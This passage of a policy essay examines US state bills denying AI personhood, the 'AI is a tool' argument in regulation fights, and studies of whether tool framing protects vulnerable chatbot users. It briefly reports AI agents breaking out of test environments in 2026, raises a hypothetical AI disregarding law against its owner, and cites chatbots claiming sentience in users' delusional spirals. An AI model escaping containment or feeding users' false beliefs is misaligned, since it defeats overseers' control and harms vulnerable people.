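| Missouri | SB 1012 | AI | Passed the Senate, rejected in a House committee |
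| Missouri | HB 1746 | AI | Passed a House committee, died at adjournment |
| South Carolina | H. 3796 | Utah's list | Never left committee |
| Washington | HB 2029 | Utah's list | Never left committee |
| Ohio | HB 469 | AI | Three hearings in 2025, no vote by August 2026 |

Rost describes all these measures as declaring that AI cannot have consciousness, personhood or moral status, but most of them deal only with personhood. Idaho's law, as quoted by the Idaho Freedom Foundation, provides only that the things on its list "shall not be granted personhood". According to Tennessee House Republicans, the sponsors of Tennessee's bill originally wanted to exclude AI from the legal meanings of "life" and "natural person" as well as "person". LegiList's *SB 837* shows that on 6 April 2026 the Senate narrowed the bill to a provision that "person" in the state's code does not include AI or machines.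 Only the Ohio bill and similar Missouri bills would both declare AI systems nonsentient and specify who pays for the harm they cause.

A ban on personhood blocks less than either side tends to assume. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to animals as well as AI, yet the state still punishes people for cruelty to animals. Its legislature could therefore protect AI systems from mistreatment without changing that law. The law does prevent an AI system's interests from becoming grounds for letting it own property, make contracts and sue, which is where most of a developer's money is at stake. A declaration that AI is not sentient would go further, because cruelty laws assume that the victim can suffer.

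Oklahoma nearly joined the four. The House passed Maynard's bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but he said in HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) that it and his two other AI bills "got caught up in the Senate". He also pointed out that none of the three was meant to regulate how businesses use AI. Yet he had said in Oklahoma Voice's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* that the personhood bill would make companies responsible for what a chatbot tells a child. As the caterer's case showed, denying personhood doesn't by itself make a company liable.

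### Ohio's House Bill 469

The Ohio bill tries to do both. Representative Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current General Assembly ends on 31 December 2026. Its text, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, is five pages long and worth reading in order, because readers disagree about whom it protects.

The Ohio bill begins by declaring AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law, and adds that nobody is to consider them conscious or self-aware. Legislators cannot make AI systems nonsentient by passing a law, so the declaration works as an instruction to courts and officials to treat them as nonsentient whatever the evidence. The bill defines AI so broadly that the declaration covers both spellcheckers, for which it is safe to assume nonsentience, and every AI system that anyone may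 build later.

Three sections then bar an AI system from marrying, serving as a company's officer or director, and owning anything. Whatever it earns or produces belongs to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. This is the most useful clause in the bill for a developer worried about claims over an AI's unpaid work, although it only confirms what people already assume.

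Under the liability section, "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" is responsible for any harm the system causes, "whether used as intended or misused". Developers and manufacturers may be liable if a defect in design, construction or instructions caused the harm. When an owner or user misuses the system, developers and manufacturers can be liable only if someone proves negligence or a design defect.

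On a quick reading, H.B. 469 does what critics of the tool framing fear, since the user pays unless the victim can prove something against the company. Claggett encouraged that reading when he told the Ohio Capital Journal, in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), that if a company's software is correct, "we're not gonna blame them for somebody misusing their software". The official summary in Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025) also states that the bill holds users liable, although the detailed section has "user or owner".

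The bill's definitions, however, make an "owner" of anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" an AI system. OpenAI created ChatGPT and operates it, so it is an owner as well as a developer, and the first sentence of the liability section applies to it. Owners must also keep proper oversight of any system that could affect people's welfare, property or safety, and failing to guard against a foreseeable risk may count as negligence. Signal Ohio reported that the bill makes developers legally responsible for the harm, which is closer to the definition than the official summary is.

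However, the words "who directed or employed the AI" could still support the shield reading. If they apply to owners as well as users, a developer could say that it built the system but that the customer directed it. That argument would be fairly good for a company that sells a model and lets others run it, but weaker for one that runs a chatbot on its own computers and charges for it. The bill also does not address cases where the same company is protected as a developer but open to liability as an owner, so a court would have to decide them.

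The guest in the peanut sauce case could sue the caterer as the user and the developer as an owner that operated the agent. She could also allege that the agent's design was defective. But Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, told the Ohio Capital Journal that product liability law generally doesn't cover software, because it isn't tangible property. If he is right, the bill's provision for liability "consistent with principles of product liability" might help her very little, and she would base her claim against the developer on its being an owner or on negligence.

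The remaining clauses mostly favour victims. No one can hold an AI system itself liable. Calling a system "aligned", "ethically trained" or "value locked" does not by itself excuse its owner or developer. Owners and developers must report serious accidents to the authorities. One section favours companies, because it protects a parent company from liability for a subsidiary's breach unless the claimant shows that someone deliberately underfunded the subsidiary, used the corporate structure to deflect liability, or controlled the risky decisions from above while using the corporate layers to avoid responsibility.

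*Ohio House Bill 469*, an essay on a discussion site, uses a case that is far-fetched today to show a gap in the bill. Suppose an AI system whose maker is dead or anonymous holds several million dollars in Bitcoin and harms someone. Under the bill, the victim could not sue the system, and the court could not recognise that the system controlled the money.

### Who wanted these laws

There is little evidence that developers are behind these bills, as one would expect if they were using the law to hold off rights claims. The sponsors' stated reasons come from religion, worry about chatbots as partners and bosses, and a dispute over the environment that has little to do with AI.

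Idaho Representative Tammy Nichols wanted to stop campaigners from winning legal rights for nature and animals, according to AP's *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*, and AI was one of several things her bill would bar from personhood. Her examples at the hearings included a tree that owns itself, an orangutan with legal personhood and a robot brothel. Washington's bill followed a vote in the city of Everett to give the Snohomish River legal rights. Its sponsor, Hunter Abell, called the bill a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2029* (2025) lists AI alongside atmospheric gases and astronomical objects.

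Supporters of these laws repeatedly cite religion. Claggett told the Ohio Capital Journal that humans differ from machines because they are made in the image of God, and that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human. Mark Pody, the Tennessee senator, wanted a line between machines and "God-created life". When Kalantry asked Nichols for her reasons, Nichols wrote that natural rights come from human dignity and the Creator, not from algorithms. Kalantry also interviewed Utah's sponsor and concluded that legislators in both states treat being genetically human as the test of personhood. She objects that this test cannot explain why the same laws keep companies as legal persons. She also opposes AI personhood, but her reasons are that AI currently has no morally relevant interests and that the status would leave victims with nobody worth suing.

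A spouse can often make medical and financial decisions for an incapacitated partner, and Claggett worries that if people could marry chatbots, software might end up making those decisions. His Tennessee counterpart, Representative Michele Reneau, mentioned AI chief executives, chatbots on election ballots and suicides among people attached to AI companions. Claggett and Maynard both wanted to stop companies from blaming their AI.

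In its known lobbying, the industry opposed the bills, or at least the parts that could cost it money. TechNet, which had also opposed California's AB 316, told Ohio legislators that the liability provisions were "an existential risk" for developers. The Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation* page lists among the supporters at the hearings an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI and the founder of FalconForge AI, a Toledo company. The founder is the only supporter listed from an AI business, and support from one small local firm is hardly evidence of a campaign by the large developers.

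Missouri's SB 1012 combined a declaration that AI is nonsentient with rules on companion chatbots and election advertising. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, opposed the bill. In NetChoice's *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* (2026), Amy Bos did not object to declaring AI nonsentient, but she did object to the clause that classified AI systems as products. She argued that they have "emergent properties" their creators did not program and are fundamentally different from traditional products. She also thought that refusing companies any credit for ethical training would discourage them from investing in it. The House committee rejected the bill unanimously on 12 May. Americans for Prosperity, a group that campaigns for less regulation, and the state Chamber of Commerce had also opposed it, the Columbia Missourian reported.

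The other Missouri bill, HB 1746, is the best evidence for the critics. As introduced, it closely followed Ohio's text and made the "owner or user" responsible for harm (Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* summarises that version). The committee's revision removed the definition of "owner" and made the "deployer or user" responsible instead. It also exempted a negligent developer or deployer from punitive damages if it had followed a set of risk-management standards, according to the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*. The first change removes the word that covers developers in Ohio's text, and the second is a kind of protection companies often request. It is unknown whether any company requested it here. One file of written submissions, *Witness Appearance Form* (2026), contains none from an AI company. Most came from individuals, and the others came from a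 group that wanted to protect human dignity and a lawyer who wanted liability to fall "squarely on the developer and deployer". The revised bill passed the committee 10–0 and died when the session ended.

The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative policy group and an early supporter of Idaho's law, made the property argument. It backed the law as a protection for the right to own and control "animals, natural resources and technology". This is close to the motive critics attribute to developers, though the group seems to have been thinking mainly about land and cattle.

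Lobbyists don't always testify in public, and a company can benefit from a law it never asked for. Still, the pattern fits a simpler explanation than fear of AI rights. Developers have so little reason to expect rights claims in the next few years that banning them is worth almost nothing to the companies, while a product liability clause could cost them a great deal in the next lawsuit.

### Laws with no date for review

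Rost mainly objects that none of these laws or bills has an expiry date or a procedure for considering new science. A legislature that declares AI nonsentient may be right, but if it is wrong, nothing in the law will alert it to the mistake. He suggests a ten-year limit after which legislators would have to renew the ban, or a clause requiring them to review it if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had materially changed. Britain took a similar approach to animals by setting up a standing committee to advise the government on their sentience.

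A legislature can repeal the bans, but Rost worries about what happens in the meantime. He compares them to the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which forbade America's main public health agency to use its funds to promote gun control. The amendment did not prohibit research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96%. The comparison is loose, as he partly concedes, because the amendment concerned the agency's own money and these laws restrict no research. Anthropic and the universities can still study machine consciousness in Idaho.

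Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon, who direct a research group on the future of citizenship, agree with Claggett about the donkey but find his bill overbroad. They argue in *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future* (2025) that it could also set a precedent elsewhere. The essay on *Ohio House Bill 469* adds a safety concern from the law professor Peter Salib, that an intelligent system the law treats purely as property has no lawful way to seek relief and so has little reason to respect the law. This concern applies only to a system with its own aims that it would pursue against its owner, and most defenders of AI welfare don't claim that any such system exists now. It would apply whether or not the system felt anything.

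The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's ban on legal personhood for animals and AI systems, arguing that it takes the decision away from judges. The case is pending. If the group wins, Utah's courts could consider personhood for either, though they might well refuse it to both.

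## How the tool framing is used in arguments over regulation

In the next few years, AI developers are more likely to face new regulation than a claim to rights by their models. A legislature could require them to publish a safety plan, test a model before release or wait for the government's permission to release it. Some opponents of these requirements argue that AI is a tool, and that the law governs tools by regulating how people use them.

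### From hammers to light regulation

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and usually goes by the name a16z, has made the argument most clearly. Its head of AI policy, Matt Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, points out that no single law tells companies how to build computers, although anyone who commits a crime with one is liable. The law treats hammers the same way, he argues. In steps, his argument runs roughly as follows:

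1. An AI model is a tool, like a computer or a hammer.
2. The law governs tools by holding people liable for harmful uses, and leaves the making of tools alone.
3. Existing law already forbids the harmful uses of AI.
4. Special duties on the people who build AI models are therefore unnecessary.

Perault adds that such duties would hurt small companies most, since a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance and a startup can't. He would still accept new laws aimed at risks for which there is evidence, provided the benefits outweighed the costs, and he thinks prosecutors may need technical training. a16z repeated the comparison with computers in its recommendations for the federal government's AI action plan.

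The second step is not true of tools in general. Cars, medicines and aircraft are tools in the broad sense that people use them for their own purposes. American law punishes drunk drivers, but it also sets standards for brakes and airbags that carmakers must certify their cars meet before selling them. A drug company must show a federal agency that a new medicine is safe and effective, and an aircraft manufacturer needs official approval of its design. Even computers must meet limits on radio interference before they go on sale.

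Perault's better example is the internet's technical protocols, which Congress did not regulate in the 1990s, while websites and their users had to obey the law. But a protocol only specifies how computers exchange data, so it can't give anyone advice on explosives.

Legislators regulate the design of aircraft and medicines because buyers can't judge it for themselves, and because a flaw can kill people who use the product exactly as intended. Neither reason applies to hammers, so a legislator who knows that AI is a tool still doesn't know whether to treat it like a hammer or like an aircraft. Perault's conclusion depends on a further premise, that the risk lies in what people choose to do with a model and not in how the developer designed it. If that premise is true, the conclusion follows fairly well whether or not anyone calls AI a tool.

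### Where the danger lies

The premise is true of some harms. A fraudster who has a chatbot polish his emails is using a product that works as it should. Other cases are mixed. In January 2025 police said that a man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel had used ChatGPT to research explosives and possible targets. Lazzaro (2025), in *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question*, notes that the information was available elsewhere and that OpenAI said the chatbot had warned him against harmful activities. But Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told her that AI differs from other tools because nobody can predict a model's outputs and the techniques for keeping models safe are "much too limited and brittle". Both problems concern the product's design. When AI agents broke out of their developers' test environments in 2026, no outside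 user had misused them.

Even where a user is plainly at fault, punishing the user may not be enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year there is a 1% chance that someone will use a model to cause $10 billion of damage, and that a safeguard costing the developer $10 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $50 million of damage a year on average, five times what it costs. If only the user is liable, the developer saves nothing by installing it. If the developer is liable too but owns only $1 billion, it can't lose more than that, so the safeguard reduces its expected losses by only $5 million a year, less than the safeguard costs. A law requiring the safeguard would solve the problem. The example is also an argument against exempting startups, since they are the developers least able to pay for a disaster.

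### What existing law leaves out

Perault's third step is partly right, because fraud is illegal whatever software the fraudster uses. But he also says that existing law can reach people who share intimate images without consent. When he was writing, in January 2025, state laws covered some of this conduct. Congress did not make it a federal crime to publish such images, including ones made with AI, until that May. The new law was a rule on use, as he recommends, but Congress probably would not have needed it if existing law had been enough.

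His examples of existing law are the rules on unfair and deceptive trade practices, antitrust, fraud and civil rights. a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a podcast from January 2026, has a similar list. Neither mentions product liability, which already applies to hammer manufacturers and is the part of existing law most likely to make a developer pay for how it built a model.

In the same podcast, a16z argues that nobody has a stable definition of AI, so lawmakers can specify only its uses. This is a fair objection to laws that define dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, because such thresholds soon become outdated. Lawmakers could instead define a model by what it can do, such as helping someone make a pathogen. The firm must think some definition is workable, because a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* asks the federal government to take charge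 of laws on "the design, construction, and performance of AI models" to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

### The public-interest case for regulating uses

People with no stake in AI companies also have good reasons to prefer rules on how AI is used. The same model can write a poem, rank job applicants or suggest a dose of medicine, and the danger depends largely on which of these it is doing. A rule against discrimination in hiring applies whether an employer uses a large model or a spreadsheet, so it stays current when the technology changes. Agencies that supervise banks and hospitals know what goes wrong in them, whereas a developer often doesn't know where its model will be used. Rules on uses also leave academics and volunteers free to build and publish models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think of AI as a normal technology, would rather make society more resilient than restrict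 who may have powerful models.

These are reasons to regulate uses well, which may mean strictly. They are weaker reasons to leave developers alone, since no rule on uses would stop an agent from escaping during training. A legislature can also regulate both uses and developers. The EU's AI Act, for example, has rules for risky uses such as hiring and separate duties for companies that build general-purpose models.

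### SB 1047

In 2024 California came close to regulating the largest models directly. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng used a version of the tool argument to oppose the bill. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go in a blender or a guided bomb, and thought lawmakers should regulate the applications. OpenAI opposed the bill for other reasons, mainly that such risks were a matter for the federal government and that the bill would slow innovation. After lawmakers amended the bill, Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

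California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. His objection is close to the argument for regulating uses, although he also warned that smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

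### Altman before the Senate

When Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, Senator Eric Schmitt complained that people in Europe were going to jail for what they wrote online, and worried that AI might end up policing misinformation. Altman replied that OpenAI wanted to give adults a lot of freedom, within wide limits, and "to trust them to be responsible with the tool" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

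*How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) quotes this remark as an example of a company shifting responsibility for harm onto its users. Altman was talking about censorship and did not mention developers' duties or who should pay for accidents. The critics still have a point, because a company that gives users more freedom can more easily blame them for harm. Six months later, OpenAI cited misuse in its defence in the Raine case.

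At the same hearing, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee, asked Altman about a European-style system in which the government approves models in advance. Altman called the idea "disastrous" because it would make it harder for American companies to compete with foreign ones. He also wanted one light federal framework instead of 50 sets of state rules, and neither argument relied on AI being a tool.

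Yet when Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman answered, "No, I think some policy is good". He compared AI to an aircraft, whose passengers don't expect to do their own safety testing. The comparison was awkward, since passengers can trust an aircraft partly because a regulator approved its design in advance. He later told another senator that future AI systems would be tools "capable of things that we can't quite wrap our heads around". If the makers of these systems don't fully understand them, it is hard to see how users could take full responsibility for them.

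### The order against state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept laws the administration considered onerous. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported concern among officials in California, which had passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) objected to headlines saying Trump had blocked such laws, because only an act of Congress or a court ruling can do that.

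The order isn't an example of the tool argument, because its main arguments concerned international competition and the burden of complying with 50 different regimes. It also didn't stop the states, which were increasingly regulating AI six months later, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a July 2026 proposal from the administration singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which the state had already repealed. The law dealt with AI in decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, so it was much closer to a rule on uses than SB 1047 had been. Someone who objected only to rules on how companies build models would have had little reason to attack it.

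Congress itself has considered overriding state laws. A House draft from June 2026, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

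By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a much tougher bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. One of the three senators leading the talks was Cruz, who had spent the 2025 hearing attacking prior approval.

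### A liability shield in Illinois

OpenAI has backed SB 3444, a bill that Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham introduced in Illinois on 4 February 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The bill would protect the developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. Developers would be protected only if they did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).

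The shield would cover only the most damaging cases. Suppose a developer was careless but not reckless, and its model caused $900 million of property damage. Ordinary law would apply, and the victims could sue for all of it. If the damage were $1.1 billion, the shield would apply and they would get nothing from the developer.

Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the bill has no way to enforce the safety plans it requires. Anat Lior told her that fault usually doesn't matter when a company does something highly dangerous, so a test of recklessness sets "the bar very low". Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has helped legislators draft bills that would increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible". In April, experts thought the bill was unlikely to pass.

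Developers don't all lobby for the same thing. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and supported a rival bill, SB 3261. That bill would require developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and would make them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

SB 3444 is good evidence that a leading developer wants less liability, but poor evidence that it uses the tool framing to get it. OpenAI said that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while letting people and businesses have the technology. It did not say that AI is only a tool, and the bill's liability shield would cover disasters that a model caused as well as those it helped someone else to cause. A company would have little use for such a law if it thought its product was a tool that was harmless in itself.

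### Companies that ask for oversight

The same companies also warn about their own technology. In 2023 Altman told senators that a new agency should license the most capable models. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) contrasts this with his later testimony. In his 2026 statement of OpenAI's principles, Altman promises users "very broad latitude" but accepts that OpenAI has to build and release AI in a way that minimises harm. He also expects that the company will sometimes have to solve serious safety problems with governments before going further. This gives the builder duties that the tool argument is supposed to make unnecessary.

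Some critics find these requests self-serving too. A licence costs a large company relatively little and may keep its smaller rivals out. Perault makes the same complaint about rules for models. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it.

The most public dispute of this kind followed OpenAI's paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published on 6 April 2026. It proposed preparing for superintelligence with measures such as public wealth funds and shorter working weeks, and Altman compared the plan to the New Deal. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) collected reactions from people who work on AI policy. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought such large changes would need serious political work, which the paper didn't offer. On that reading, he wrote,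 it was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism".

Others were kinder about OpenAI's paper. Lucia Velasco, an economist who used to lead AI policy at a United Nations office, called OpenAI "the most interested party" in the debate but thought the paper deserved to be taken seriously as a starting point. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, gave OpenAI credit for writing the ideas down, although she had heard most of them in the Senate two years earlier. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, has accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate its critics, but he liked the paper's suggestions for company audits, incident reporting by companies, and government restrictions on certain uses of AI.

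Leicht's charge looked stronger within days, when OpenAI's support for the Illinois shield became public. But the paper can't have been a cover for the tool argument, because a plan to rebuild the economy around superintelligence hardly presents AI as only a tool.

### Leading the Future

Calvin also hoped that the paper would end attacks on politicians who supported similar policies. He meant those by Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million and supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife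 are also among the largest donors. Andreessen and Horowitz founded the firm where Perault works. This is the closest link between the tool argument and political money, though the donors may have had other reasons for wanting light regulation.

The network's main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary in June 2026. Public First, a rival network that favours stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that none of it goes towards elections, and that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. Bores still lost the primary, the most expensive contest over AI regulation,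 to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that the AI networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested seats in the general election, and campaign-finance observers told him that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Altman said the same month that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Leading the Future's affiliates did spend $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that AI and cryptocurrency committees together spent $250 million on the elections, and that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

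## Whether calling AI a tool protects vulnerable users

Defenders of the tool framing also argue that telling people plainly what a chatbot is can protect them without a regulator. The best argument for doing so starts with users who have already been harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines chatbot conversations in which people became caught up in delusions. Every participant had misjudged the chatbot's sentience, and one wrote that "this is a conversation between two sentient beings". In all but one participant's logs, the chatbot had claimed to feel emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience in its next three messages.

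*Tool or Companion?* argues that fluent and apparently sympathetic replies lead people to treat a chatbot as a social being, and that this is misleading and especially risky for vulnerable people. Someone who thinks a chatbot understands them may trust its advice too much, come to depend on it, or take its agreement as independent support for a delusion. Telling them clearly that it is only a tool ought to help.

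Telling vulnerable users that AI is a tool protects them only if the message changes what they believe, the new belief changes how they use the chatbot, and the change in use leaves them better off. The chat logs can't show any of this because they come from people whose conversations had already gone badly wrong, and delusions may have led some of them to believe the chatbot was sentient, rather than that belief causing the delusions.

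### How many people see a mind in a chatbot

The share of people who attribute a mind to AI depends heavily on how researchers ask. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a representative survey in which about 20% of American adults said that sentient AI already exists. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes on harmless topics. The participants knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to pretend to be human. Afterwards, 75% rated it as conscious and 78% as empathetic.

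The 75% probably overstates the belief that worries defenders. Participants answered on a five-point scale, and some may have meant only that the chatbot was alert and responsive. When the researchers asked what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They talked about how the conversation flowed, whether the chatbot grasped their point of view and how fast it answered. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who expects a label to prevent this belief, since all the participants had been told what they were talking to.

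The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that only one in ten used chatbots for emotional support, and a smaller share used them for companionship.

### Whether the message changes what people believe

The most direct test of the word "tool" is *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, by Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025). In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch a roughly five-minute video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

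The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The tool video did not lower it below the level of people who had watched nothing. The team found the same pattern with 604 new participants nine months later. Not presenting chatbots as companions may therefore help, but also calling them tools seems to do little. One reason may be that these participants attributed little emotion to the models to begin with. Those outside the companion group rated the models' emotional capacities at only 1.62 on average, close to the bottom of the scale. The tool video might work better on someone who already believes that a chatbot loves them, but the team did not look for such people.

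Subtler changes of wording have even less effect. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave American adults seven or eight pages of articles about AI, in versions that differed only in how much they described AI in human terms. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The 718 participants who read these articles answered questions about the loss of human control, the replacement of workers and other topics, both before and after reading. They also ranked the user, the developer and the AI itself by their responsibility for various accidents.

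The combined results favoured no effect of wording on every measure but one, which was inconclusive. Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe and came away with a much worse opinion of AI's effect on society, so a single reading could change minds even though human-like phrasing didn't. The results are also a reason for caution about the earlier experiments on blame, which used stronger descriptions than journalism usually does. Hou and colleagues point out that years of exposure might still have an effect that one session does not.

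A chatbot's behaviour over several weeks seems to matter more than how people describe it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute made five versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 by altering its internal activity. The warmest version joked, simulated emotion and claimed experiences of its own, while the coldest was formal and avoided any relationship. The team assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

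On average, people still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend, but those with the warmer versions placed it about 14 points closer to "friend" on a 100-point scale. They also rated AI 11 points higher on how conscious it seems and 5 points higher on how conscious it really is. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation, and a month later their beliefs about whether AI is really conscious showed no such effect. That fits a second experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, with 2,400 people in six countries. After one conversation, a chatbot with a human name, informal language and a warm manner seemed more humanlike to people, but no more conscious.

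If a developer calls its chatbot a tool but designs it to act like a friend, users are therefore likely to come to see it as a friend. Nobody has yet combined the two experiments by giving people a warm chatbot for a month and repeatedly telling half of them that it is a tool.

### Whether the belief changes what people do

In their second study, Chen and colleagues also tested whether the videos affected how much people relied on an AI. Participants answered eight hard factual questions with help from a made-up system called Theta, which was wrong half the time and contradicted itself half the time. Those who had seen the tool video gave the same answer as Theta 74% of the time, compared with 76% for those who had seen no video and 77% for those who had seen the companion video. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

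The machine video, which explained how a language model produces text, did make people less likely to agree with Theta when it contradicted itself. They agreed 57% of the time, compared with an average of 62% across all the groups. Explaining how the system works may make people warier in a way that calling it a tool doesn't. In the first study, the tool video, which described what the models are good for, left people trusting the models' output more than the companion video did.

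Calling AI a tool may do little to protect users if they follow a chatbot's advice because they think it is clever, not because they think it has feelings. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked people what mental states they attributed to a language model, then let them revise their decisions after seeing its advice. Those who attributed consciousness to the model were no more likely to take its advice, and those who attributed more experience to it, such as emotions, took less. Attributing intelligence to the model was strongly correlated with taking its advice. Because the study measured correlations, it can't show how changing these beliefs would affect trust. But it suggests that a user who hears "this is only a tool, and a very capable one" might stop believing the model has feelings, which was harmless,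 and still trust it too much because they think it is intelligent.

Calling AI a tool could still limit emotional attachment, because people are less likely to miss something they regard as an appliance. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used warmer versions of the chatbot reported more sadness when conversations ended (6 points more on a 100-point scale) and more interest in having AI companions in future. But the researchers changed the chatbot's whole manner, so the attachment may have come from its warmth rather than from what people believed it was.

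*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) provides a smaller part of the answer. Its participants either talked to the companion chatbot Replika or played word games. Participants who wanted company more saw the chatbot as more human, and the more human it seemed, the more they thought it affected their interactions with other people. This effect could be good or bad. Seeing the chatbot as human also grew out of a need for company, which calling AI a tool would not change.

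### Whether the change reduces harm

In a 2025 trial on chatbots and loneliness from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person one of three modes (text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive voice) and one of three types of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended).

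People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. These links were statistically clear but small. The researchers did not control how long anyone talked, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

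The trial's results on the tool framing conflict. People who thought of the chatbot as a friend were more dependent on it and socialised less, as defenders of that framing would predict. But among people who talked for longer each day, the neutral voice, the most tool-like version in the trial, was associated with less socialising and more compulsive use than text was. It also failed to offer support in about 13% of its messages, compared with 8% for the expressive voice. A chatbot that behaves like a tool may be worse at responding to someone in distress.

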